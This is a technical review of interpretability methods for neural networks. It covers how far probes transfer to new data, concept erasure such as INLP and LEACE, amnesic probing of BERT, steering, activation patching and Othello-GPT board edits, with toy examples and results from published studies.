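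With few conditions, transfer can also happen by chance. Bernardi and colleagues therefore compare each result with the result expected from the same number of conditions at random positions. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applies the method to eight conditions, four on each side of the feature. It trains a probe on three conditions from each side, tests it on the remaining two, and averages over all 16 ways of choosing them. Marks's experiment also had eight conditions, so the same procedure would work on it directly.

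### New combinations of features

A probe can fail to transfer even when the activations contain no XOR. The three arrows in a plane, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), show this. Suppose the training data include every combination of up to two features except "1 and 3". The widest-margin probe for feature 1 then has the direction (0.87, 0.5) and outputs "true" when its score is above 0.43.

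| Features on | Activation | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | false |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | false |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.87 | false |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | −0.87 | false |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.87 | true |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.87 | true |
| 1 and 3 (new) | (0.5, −0.87) | 0 | false |

The probe classifies all the training cases correctly but misclassifies the new combination. It has learned to correct for interference from feature 2, which often accompanies feature 1, and this correction increases the interference from feature 3. The first coordinate alone separates all seven cases, so a better linear probe exists, but nothing in the training data favours it.

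If the feature directions were perpendicular, the widest-margin probe would point along feature 1's direction and classify the new combination correctly. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) analyses this ideal case, in which the activations form a regular grid. A network in superposition cannot have such a grid for all its features.

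*Stop Probing, Start Coding* tests new combinations on a larger scale, using synthetic activations that are plain sums of feature directions. The target feature appears only with one half of the features in the training data and only with the other half in the test data. With up to 500 features, a linear probe was 83% accurate on the new combinations. The paper's nonlinear method, which searches for the sparsest combination of features, reached 92% even when it had to learn the feature directions first. With many more features, learning the directions became too hard, and the method became less accurate than the probe.

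Nobody has shown this failure on a real language model. The paper also tests its methods on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, but only on familiar kinds of text, because no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts. The synthetic result still affects how to interpret a failed transfer, which could come from an XOR direction, interference between crowded features, or an ordinary correlation in the training data. One cannot tell which from the accuracy alone.

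### Transfer as evidence

Successful transfer makes it more likely that the model represents the feature, because it rules out rival explanations. If a truth probe stays accurate on popular misconceptions, it is not merely detecting what people widely believe. If it also works on arithmetic after training on geography, it partly meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity. However, each test covers only some of the ways new data can differ from the training data, and researchers rarely know in advance which differences will matter. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) raises this concern about deception probes, which can perform well on familiar data but unevenly on other data.

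Transfer to new data does not show that the model uses the feature, because deleting every layer after the probed one would not change the result of the transfer test. The same is true of reverse predictivity and spectral concentration.

Probes for incidental functions can also transfer. If both *a* and *b* vary in the training data, a probe for their XOR should transfer from statements about cities to statements about rivers roughly as well as probes for *a* and *b* do. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that a probe for the direction of cause and effect, trained on questions about everyday things, was 84% and 91% accurate on two sets of questions about made-up words, although the models' yes-or-no answers often did not reflect that direction. The models may use the information for something other than these answers, but the probe's transfer is not evidence that they do.

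A network may still use a feature even if a probe for it fails to transfer. A probe trained only on film reviews may detect a mixture of sentiment and an XOR, while the network's later layers, trained on data in which almost everything varied, could extract sentiment alone. Those layers could also extract sentiment differently in different contexts, which no single linear probe would capture.

Even a probe that transfers perfectly may give the wrong direction for testing whether the model uses a feature. As with "cat" and "happy", the direction that best reads a feature can differ from the direction in which the activation moves when the feature changes. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) points out that accuracy tests only the reading direction. Changing the feature inside the model requires the direction in which the activation moves.

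## Removing what the probe reads

Researchers test whether the layers after the probed one need a feature by removing it from the activations while the network runs and checking whether the output gets worse. The test works only if they remove the whole feature and little else, and both conditions are hard to meet.

### Three methods of removal

Single-direction ablation subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the probe direction. If $\hat w$ is that direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is

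$$h' = h - (\hat w \cdot h)\,\hat w.$$

After the ablation, the old probe gives every input the same answer. A new probe may still succeed, as it does in the earlier example of a network that stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). The old probe for "cat" points along (0.8, −0.6). Ablating this direction changes "cat" to (0.36, 0.48), which is 0.6 times the direction for "happy". The activations still carry information about cats, but "cat" now has the same effect on them as "happy" at 60% strength.

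Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out* (2020), repeats the step. It trains a probe, ablates its direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and so on:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k - (\hat w_k \cdot h_k)\,\hat w_k.$$

The procedure stops when no new probe does better than always guessing the most common answer. In the cat example this takes two steps, which remove both dimensions and so erase "happy" as well.

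LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs to be applied only once. It relies on a theorem from *LEACE* (2023) that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the feature. Equal averages are enough because the usual training losses are convex, so a probe's average loss over the examples with a given value is at least its loss at their average activation. When these averages are equal, the probe gives the same output at all of them, and always guessing that output would do at least as well as the probe.

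So it is enough to remove the difference $\delta$ between the average activation with the feature and the average without it. For a true-or-false feature, the smallest linear change that does so is

$$h' = h - \frac{g \cdot (h - \mu)}{g \cdot \delta}\,\delta, \qquad g = \Sigma^{+}\delta,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average activation, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\Sigma^{+}$ is its (pseudo-)inverse. The vector *g* is the direction of the best least-squares probe. LEACE therefore measures the feature along the probe direction but subtracts it along the direction in which the activation moves. The table shows what each method does if "cat" and "happy" are independent.

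| Method | What "cat" still contributes | What "happy" still contributes |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Ablating the probe direction | (0.36, 0.48) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| INLP | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Ablating $\delta$ | (0, 0) | (0, 0.8) |
| LEACE | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |

The fourth row, mean projection, is a simpler relative of LEACE. In tests on gender in word embeddings, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection blocked linear probes about as well as many rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the embedding space less.

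The LEACE guarantee does not rule out every accurate linear classifier. If an activation contains only *a* and *b*, the average activation is the same whether their XOR is true or false. The XOR therefore counts as erased before LEACE changes anything, but a linear classifier can still get 75% of cases right. The guarantee also holds only for the data used to compute the averages. As He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a logistic probe will fail on those data by construction, so checking the erasure with a new probe is informative only on new data. They show that the squared difference between the averages that remains on new data grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples.

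### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed one property at a time from BERT's final activations, then used the output step to predict each word from what was left. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicts 94% of words correctly when they are visible in the input.

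| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
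| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for the task (rank correlation about 0.09 in size, p = 0.87). With only six properties, though, the correlation would have needed to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The result for phrase boundaries is stronger evidence. Probes read them with 83–85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet removing them did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers had already used this information. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers did hurt performance somewhat.

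The large losses in the table are less convincing. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them leaves 30 for everything else. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments, first with INLP and then with gentler methods. The figures are the percentages of words BERT still got right.

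| Property | INLP | Random, same number | LEACE | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

In this replication, INLP did less damage than random removal for two of the three properties, so those results are no evidence that BERT uses those two properties. With LEACE, all three removals did more damage than random removal, but the loss for grammatical relations shrank from 85 points to 7, which means most of the original loss came from damage to other information.

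Elazar and colleagues' second control was to give the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrain the output step. If the accuracy returns, the missing property was probably responsible for the loss. After LEACE, accuracy returned to about 97% for all three properties. It can exceed the original 94% because the output step was retrained. In a small sample of words, LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy by 68 percentage points on determiners such as "the" but did not lower it on nouns and verbs. One would expect part of speech to matter more for determiners, because knowing that a word is a determiner leaves few candidates.

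The effect of removing a feature depends on both the layer and the method. In *LEACE*, erasing part of speech from BERT did the most harm at layer 11. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, and probes read part of speech best at earlier layers. Later layers can also restore a removed feature. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the layers above were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than normal.

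*LEACE* introduces concept scrubbing, which erases a concept from the activations at each layer in turn, passing the altered activations on to the next layer. Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA-13B raised its prediction loss from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte, while scrubbing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.66. A cruder erasure method raised the loss to 3.26, so the apparent importance of a concept depends on the method used to erase it.

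### When the feature is correlated with something useful

Removing a feature can hurt a network that never used it, because the removal may also take out part of a correlated feature. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a maximum-margin probe can put weight on a correlated feature even when the target feature alone would give it 100% accuracy. The correlated feature only has to help with the hardest cases.

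Suppose a network stores *b* in its first coordinate and *a* in its second, each as +1 or −1, and later layers read only the first. A probe for *a* trained on correlated data points along (0.6, 0.8). Ablating this direction changes the first coordinate from *b* to

$$b - 0.6\,(0.6\,b + 0.8\,a) = 0.64\,b - 0.48\,a.$$

When both features are +1, the reading falls from 1 to 0.16, and a little noise can flip the answer. The output gets worse, and the later layers now respond to *a*, which they had ignored before. An experimenter who saw only the loss would conclude that the network had been using *a*. Removing a random direction for comparison doesn't expose this mistake, because it overlaps very little with *b*.

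LEACE does not solve the problem. In a set of chest X-rays studied by He and colleagues, 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. A perfect diagnostic score, 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, would average 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. Erasing the tube information makes these averages equal. If erasure only shifts each group's scores, the scores for images with a tube must fall by 0.77 relative to the rest. A collapsed lung with a tube then scores only 0.23 above a healthy lung without one, although the original score never depended on tubes.

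Balancing the data avoids this by making the correlation zero. He and colleagues propose another remedy, a version of LEACE that removes only the differences between images with the same diagnosis. In their tests, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE.

### Two studies of bracket sequences

Two studies from 2026 used nested brackets, such as ( [ ] { } ), to compare what probes read with what networks need. Brackets suit this comparison because researchers can calculate every relevant quantity exactly. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict the next bracket. The correct closing bracket depends on the type of the most recent bracket still open. Depth is the number of brackets open at a given point.

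In the harder versions of the task, linear probes explained 71–89% of the variance in depth, but ablating the depth directions had no effect on accuracy. Sharma and colleagues then blocked a single attention link, the one from the closing position back to the matching opening bracket. Accuracy on distant pairs fell by 0.967, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random link. They conclude that the network relies on this link and does not need the depth directions, even though probes can read them.

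Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, disputes that kind of inference. Suppose a network writes a feature *y* twice, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses only the first coordinate. Ablating the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. The output then collapses if the later layers read the first coordinate, but doesn't change if they read the second. Either way, a new probe can still read *y* perfectly from the second coordinate, so the ablation has not removed the feature.

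Jiang checks an ablation by training a new probe afterward. The experiments used four-layer networks of five architectures, each trained to output the same quantity that the probe had to read. On three tasks (bracket depth, the parity of a string of bits, and the result of a series of permutations), the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's in 58 of 60 runs. On the parity and permutation tasks, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance when the probe direction was ablated. These near-zero losses were false negatives, because the networks had to output the parity or the permutation and so certainly depended on it.

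Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 of the 128 dimensions. For parity and permutations, the networks lost 78–98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 4%. The same test on two pretrained language models, fine-tuned to output parity, gave the following results. A loss of 1 means accuracy falls to chance.

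| Model | Loss after INLP | Loss after random removal |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.89 | 0.013 |

These erasures removed up to 256 of 768 dimensions, but most were incomplete. Only 4 of 16 runs across parity and bracket depth reduced the probe to chance, so a full erasure might harm performance more. The comparison is much less clear for bracket depth, because random removal alone worsened Pythia's performance by 0.42.

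Jiang concludes that ablating a single probe direction can't test necessity, whether performance drops a lot or hardly at all. That is right if necessity means the network could not do the task without the feature. But a large drop can still be evidence that the network uses the direction. In the transformer trained on bracket depth, ablating one direction reduced accuracy by close to a third, while ablating random directions along which the activations varied about as much barely reduced it. Later layers evidently read that direction, even if the same information was available elsewhere.

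The result also concerns probe directions, not single directions in general. In the two-copy example, the average activation moves along (1, 1) when *y* changes, and ablating this one direction removes all information about *y*. For a two-valued feature such as parity, LEACE needs to remove only one direction, where INLP removed dozens or hundreds, so using LEACE would make the random comparison much easier to pass.

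Sharma and colleagues do not report refitting a probe after ablation, so their experiment does not establish that depth was gone. The network may also have used depth in a way the experiment did not test. They trained their depth probes on the activations after the last layer, where attention has already found the matching bracket. If they also ablated depth there, as their description suggests, they tested only the final output step, which needs the type of the open bracket, not the depth. Depth could be useful earlier for finding the matching bracket, since that is the last one opened at the current depth.

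An experiment in their appendix supports the same conclusion. They removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products determine where attention goes. Attention to the matching bracket, normally around 0.98, fell by 0.78 to 0.89 when they removed 8 to 32 dimensions. They infer that attention probably uses the decodable geometry. The appendix gives no figure for removing random directions from the queries and keys, which matters because removing random directions from the network's activations had done a lot of damage.

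The result on the attention link still stands, since it doesn't depend on a probe. But a null result from blocking one link would need the same caution as one from ablating a direction. In a companion experiment on verb agreement, Sharma and colleagues blocked the link from the verb to its subject. Blocking it in the second layer reduced three of four networks to chance, but the fourth collapsed only when they blocked it in both layers.

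### What incidental functions add

Even an erasure that defeats every linear probe can leave the feature available to the next layer. Suppose the activations carry *a*, *b* and their XOR along perpendicular directions, with all four cases equally common. Then *a* is uncorrelated with the other two, and LEACE removes only its own direction. But *a* is itself the XOR of what remains, so two neurons in the next layer can rebuild it. A new linear probe on all the data would perform at chance, so the refit check would miss this. A probe trained only on inputs where *b* is true would read *a* perfectly, because there the XOR is always the opposite of *a*. LEACE can leave information of this kind even if *a* and *b* are independent, as He and colleagues prove. They also found that after they erased one attribute of a face from the activations of four image models, the attribute was still partly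 readable among faces that shared a second attribute. Marks's subtraction of group averages had the same effect in a language model, erasing "not" but leaving its XOR with the name readable. The probe is therefore worth refitting within groups as well as on the whole dataset.

A trained network may not recover *a* this way. During training, its next layer could always read *a* directly, so it may have no neurons that combine *b* with a faint XOR. But Jiang reports that one small Mamba model trained on parity lost no accuracy after INLP had reduced a fresh probe's accuracy to 51.4%, so the model must have recovered parity from something the linear probe missed.

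Making *a* unreadable within each value of *b* requires removing the direction for *a* XOR *b* as well as the direction for *a*. If *a* has readable XORs with 50 other features, that means removing 51 directions, and more if XORs of three or more features are also readable. Each removal could damage other features.

Erasing an XOR to test whether a network uses it has the opposite problem, because the network could get worse even if nothing uses the XOR. If the later layers use *a*, *b* and their AND, and the XOR is a by-product, erasing the XOR leaves only the linear approximation of the AND, ½(*a* + *b*) − ¼. A later layer that compares the AND with ½ would be unaffected, but one that needs its exact value would get a value that is off by ¼ every time.

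### Damage to overlapping features

Superposition makes clean removal harder because the directions of different features overlap. In the earlier example of three arrows in a plane, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), ablating the first turns the other two into (0, 0.87) and (0, −0.87). These are only slightly shorter, but they now point in opposite directions, so when both features are on they cancel and the activation is the same as when no features are on. Before the ablation, their sum was (−1, 0), which is easy to distinguish from zero. LEACE would have the same effect if the three features were independent and equally common, since removing one direction from a plane leaves only one dimension.

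Removing one direction usually does much less harm in a large model. It reduces every other feature's squared length by a fraction equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. For random directions in *d* dimensions, this fraction averages 1/*d*, so removing *k* directions takes away about *k*/*d*. That is a third for Jiang's 256 directions out of 768, and 96% for the 738 directions that Elazar and colleagues removed from BERT.

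Random subspaces of the same size control for this average damage but not for the overlap between related features. If "Christmas" and "December" have similar directions, removing one will weaken the other far more than removing a random subspace would. A better comparison would be to remove several related features, including the target, one at a time and check whether removing the target does the most harm to the behaviour that should depend on it. Random directions can also be too weak a control because they may account for much less of the variance in the activations than the probe direction. Jiang therefore matched the two for variance in some tests.

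Conversely, Jiang found that in Mamba-130M, the activations varied no more along the parity probe's direction than along a random one. Ablating that direction reduced performance by only 0.02%, but there was almost nothing along it to remove. Ablating a faint XOR should also have little effect, whatever later layers do with it.

### Interpreting a null result and a loss

If ablating one probe direction changes nothing, this shows only that the later layers did not need that direction on the inputs tested. If a fuller erasure changes nothing, and new probes fail on new data, including within groups, this shows that the later layers can do the task without a linearly readable version of the feature at that layer. This result is more persuasive if the same procedure lowers the same model's performance when used to erase a feature the model is known to need.

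If removing the probe's directions lowers accuracy clearly more than comparable random removals do, the network depends on something in those directions. Attributing the drop to the probed feature requires ruling out features that correlate with it or overlap with it in direction. Balanced data help rule out the correlated features. The case for the probed feature is also stronger if restoring the labels restores the accuracy, or if the errors are the kind that missing the feature would cause.

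Nobody seems to have erased an arbitrary XOR, such as the XOR of "Alice" and "not", from a language model. If the model got no worse, that would count against the idea that models compute such XORs because they are useful. A drop in performance would be less informative, because the AND of the two features would explain it equally well.

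## Changing what the probe reads

Erasing a feature usually makes a network's output worse, but so do many other kinds of damage. Setting the feature to a different value is a more specific test, because the new output should be predictable from the concept. If a network uses a direction for grammatical number, moving a singular subject's activation to the plural side should change the next verb from "walks" to "walk" and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged, which random damage would rarely do.

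### Three ways to set a feature

Steering, the simplest method, adds a multiple of some direction *v* to the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) measures the strength α in units of the average gap between two languages, so that α = 1 moves a typical activation from one language to the other, and tries values up to 30. A large enough push in almost any direction will change the output, so the result means little unless it is compared with pushes of the same length in other directions. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compares against 100 random directions and ten directions between unrelated pairs of tokens, and counts a direction as causal only if its effect is clearly larger than those of both groups.

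Steering also needs a positive control, a push that should work if the method works at all. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) specified one in advance, which was to push the model towards a different answer at the point where it gives its answer. This changed none of 400 answers, so the paper drew no conclusion from its steering experiment.

Activation patching takes the new value from a second run of the network. One runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies part of the source activation into the base run, and lets the base run continue. To copy only the part in a chosen subspace, let the columns of a matrix *V* be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span it. Then

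$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + V V^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

The copied values all occur naturally, although their combination with the rest of the base activation may not.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which subspace to swap. DAS starts from a hypothesis about the network's algorithm. For example, the hypothesis might be that a network that adds three numbers first computes the sum of the first two. If the base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 0, replacing the base run's partial sum of 3 with the source run's 9 should then change the output from 6 to 12. DAS adjusts *V* by gradient descent until swaps produce the outputs that the hypothesis predicts. Its score is the share of new swaps that produce the predicted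 output.

DAS learns its direction from effects on the output, rather than from labels as a probe does. If no later layer uses an XOR, DAS should therefore, in principle, find no direction for it, even if a probe can predict it perfectly.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is still one of the clearest cases in which a probe found something the network uses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal Othello moves from lists of earlier moves alone. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When they picked one of the four possible opening moves and left out every training game that began with it, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

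Li and colleagues used probes with a hidden layer because linear probes read black and white poorly. These were wrong only 1.7% of the time, but such a probe might work out part of the board by itself, so the intervention was the more important evidence. To change one square, they adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the new contents. The rules of Othello determine which moves are legal on the new board, so they compared those *N* moves with the network's top *N* predictions and counted every illegal move included and every legal move left out.

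Half of the 2,000 test cases were boards that no legal game can reach. The network could not have learned from its training games which moves to predict for these boards, so to succeed, its later layers must apply something like the rules to whatever board the activations represent.

Nanda then found a simpler description of the same board. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he describes noticing neurons that fired on every other move, which led him to label discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. He suspected that the earlier nonlinear probes had read this relative colour and whose turn it was, then computed their XOR. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) replaced gradient descent with a single addition at each layer, using the direction of a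 linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty". The table shows the average number of errors per board before and after the intervention, both measured against the edited board.

| Edit | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Change a square, reachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a square, unreachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc with a linear direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
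| Empty a square with a linear direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Board edit after move 30 (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Subtract "captured on this move" (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.49 |

The last row is harder to interpret. A captured disc always takes the colour of the player who has just moved, so all captured discs have the same relative colour. Subtracting the "captured" direction may therefore work partly by changing the relative colour.

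In the second half of a game, the network often computes the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler circuits can find many late moves, perhaps because most empty squares are legal by then. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions, so the network seems to use that representation even when it has another way to find legal moves.

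The edits work best when made at several layers, and Li and colleagues got their best results by editing five in a row. After an edit at one layer, the next layer can restore the original disc because it still has access to the old board at earlier positions in the game. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the residual stream to scratch paper, on which some layers are still computing the board while others already use it. When a single-layer edit fails, it may therefore not have lasted long enough to affect the model's output.

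Later work supports the original finding. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with predictions made from summaries of the moves, without working out captures. A linear probe for relative colour closed 92% of the gap between the best such prediction and perfect accuracy. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) edited several squares at once by adding up the directions, and errors stayed close to zero. However, they tried every combination of ten strengths for each edit on every test board, which makes low error counts easier to reach.

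They also trained a probe that builds its directions from one vector per square and one per colour. It needs 57.5% as many parameters as the separate linear probes and edits the board just as well. The same intervention can therefore support two descriptions of the representation, as a list of directions or as a structure that combines squares with colours.

The main limitation is that Othello has complete rules, so a short program can calculate what the network should predict after any edit, however strange. Few concepts in a language model allow such precise predictions about the effect of an edit.

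### Truth directions that read alike and act differently

Two probes can classify equally well even though adding their directions to a model's activations has very different effects. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark prompted LLaMA-2 to judge statements about the meaning of Spanish words, and pushed the activations of false statements towards "true" and those of true statements towards "false". They took directions from three probes: logistic regression, contrast-consistent search, and the difference between the average true and false activations. The probes had similar accuracy, but using the difference in averages usually changed the model's answers much more than using the other two directions.

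The earlier example, with "cat" stored along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), shows one reason. Suppose later layers read "cat" with (1, −0.75) and "happy" with (0, 1.25), so that neither reading is affected by the other feature. Moving the activation by (1, 0) raises the "cat" reading by 1 and doesn't change the "happy" reading. Moving it along the probe direction, (0.8, −0.6), far enough to raise "cat" by 1 also lowers "happy" by 0.6. The tilt that lets the probe read "cat" without interference from "happy" therefore makes its direction worse for adding "cat" to the activation. If steering with a logistic probe's direction fails, one should try the difference in averages before concluding that the model doesn't use the feature.

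The gap between reading and changing also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) studied facts such as which country a city is in. For "Paris is part of", the researchers subtracted a direction for France, added one for Germany, and counted the edit as a success if "Germany" became more likely than "France".

| Model and subject | Correct category read | Category changed |
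|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, organisms | 90% | 65% |
| Qwen3 14B, organisms | 80% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, research topics | 69% | 14% |
| Qwen3 14B, research topics | 58% | 12% |

Random directions of the same length almost never changed the category. In Llama 3.1 8B, they did so in 0.14% of cases, compared with 56% for the chosen directions. But directions from ordinary linear classifiers changed it in only 35% of cases in the same model, so part of any failure may come from how the direction was found. The low scores for Qwen3 14B therefore do not establish that the model makes little use of these categories.

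Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that a simple signal-to-noise ratio predicts how well steering works. The ratio is the squared distance between the average activations of two groups, divided by the total variance within the groups. Across 38 datasets, its correlation with the effect of steering was 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. In synthetic activations with overlapping features, the ratio closely tracked how well the estimated direction matched the true one (rank correlation 0.91), but was nearly unrelated to the greatest overlap between features. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that these are correlations, but the results suggest that steering often fails because the direction is poorly estimated.

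This matters for incidental XORs because they tend to be faint. In the earlier simple model with equal noise in 5,120 dimensions, a faint feature whose averages lie 6 standard deviations apart has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.004, against about 0.04 for a stronger feature whose averages lie 20 apart. With 100 balanced examples, the cosine between the estimated and true directions would be only about 0.39 for the faint feature and 0.81 for the stronger one. With 2,400 examples, the cosines rise to 0.90 and 0.99. A small steering experiment could therefore miss the effect of a faint XOR even if later layers used it.

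### Splitting a truth probe into features

A probe direction may combine parts that affect the output with parts that only help the probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate these for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with the model under instructions to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation as a sum of learned directions $d_i$, each scaled by a feature activation $f_i$ that is usually zero. The probe's score then splits into one contribution from each feature:

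$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i).$$

They ranked all 16,384 features twice, once by the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe, and once by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to $f_i$. The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though chance would give fewer than one, and their correlation was 0.10.

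Tiwari and colleagues then ablated groups of features in the activation rather than setting truth to a new value. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer in 13% of cases, and removing 54 flipped it in 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. The gap was smaller when they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half: removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

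Another comparison in the same paper, with 16 features in every group, changes how one should read the small overlap.

| Features removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Most aligned with the probe direction | 6.1% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The method in the first row selected features by their contribution to the probe's score, $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$, without using the model's answers. Yet these features affected the answers more than any other group, and nearly as much as removing the whole probe direction, which flipped 18.1% of them. The main problem is therefore ranking features by their weights alone. A feature that aligns closely with the probe but is rarely active contributes little to the probe's score or the model's output.

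For some probes, which features have the largest weights depends on how strongly training penalizes large weights. A logistic probe on the same activations kept at least 98% training accuracy under very different penalties. But when the 30 features with the largest weights under the strongest penalty were combined with the 30 under no penalty, only 7% of the features in the combined set were on both lists.

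The flips also do not establish that the features represent truth. In one run, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way. Removing the features may have taken away evidence for "True", which would explain the imbalance. This shows that the features influence the answer, but an intervention that reversed truth values should change answers in both directions.

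### When a patch works through a dormant pathway

An intervention can produce exactly the predicted output without acting on anything the network normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this happens when a direction combines two parts, one that varies with the feature but has no effect on the output, and a "dormant" one that could affect the output but stays constant on normal inputs.

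Suppose a network turns an input *x* into the activation (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The second number is normally 0, so the output is just the third number, *x*. Take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5.

| What one patches | Activation after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| first number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
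| third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch succeeds perfectly, although neither the first nor the second number affects the output in normal operation. The source differs from the base along the direction (1, 1, 0) because of the first number, and the patch spreads that difference over both numbers. This gives the second number a value it never has in a normal run, which changes the output.

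Makelov and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives something. Using DAS, they found a direction in one layer's neurons that changed the model's choice. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. They also found a direction in the residual stream that did not have this problem.

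Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagree with this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the definition also covers explanations that people would intuitively accept, and that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches.

A definition of this kind can wrongly count a patch as an illusion. Suppose the activation is (*x*, 0) and the output is the sum of its two numbers. Patching the first number clearly gives the right explanation. But the patched direction, (1, 0), is the sum of (1, −1), which cannot affect the output, and (0, 1), which is dormant. Requiring the two parts to be perpendicular rules out this split, so whether a patch counts as an illusion can depend on which splits the definition allows.

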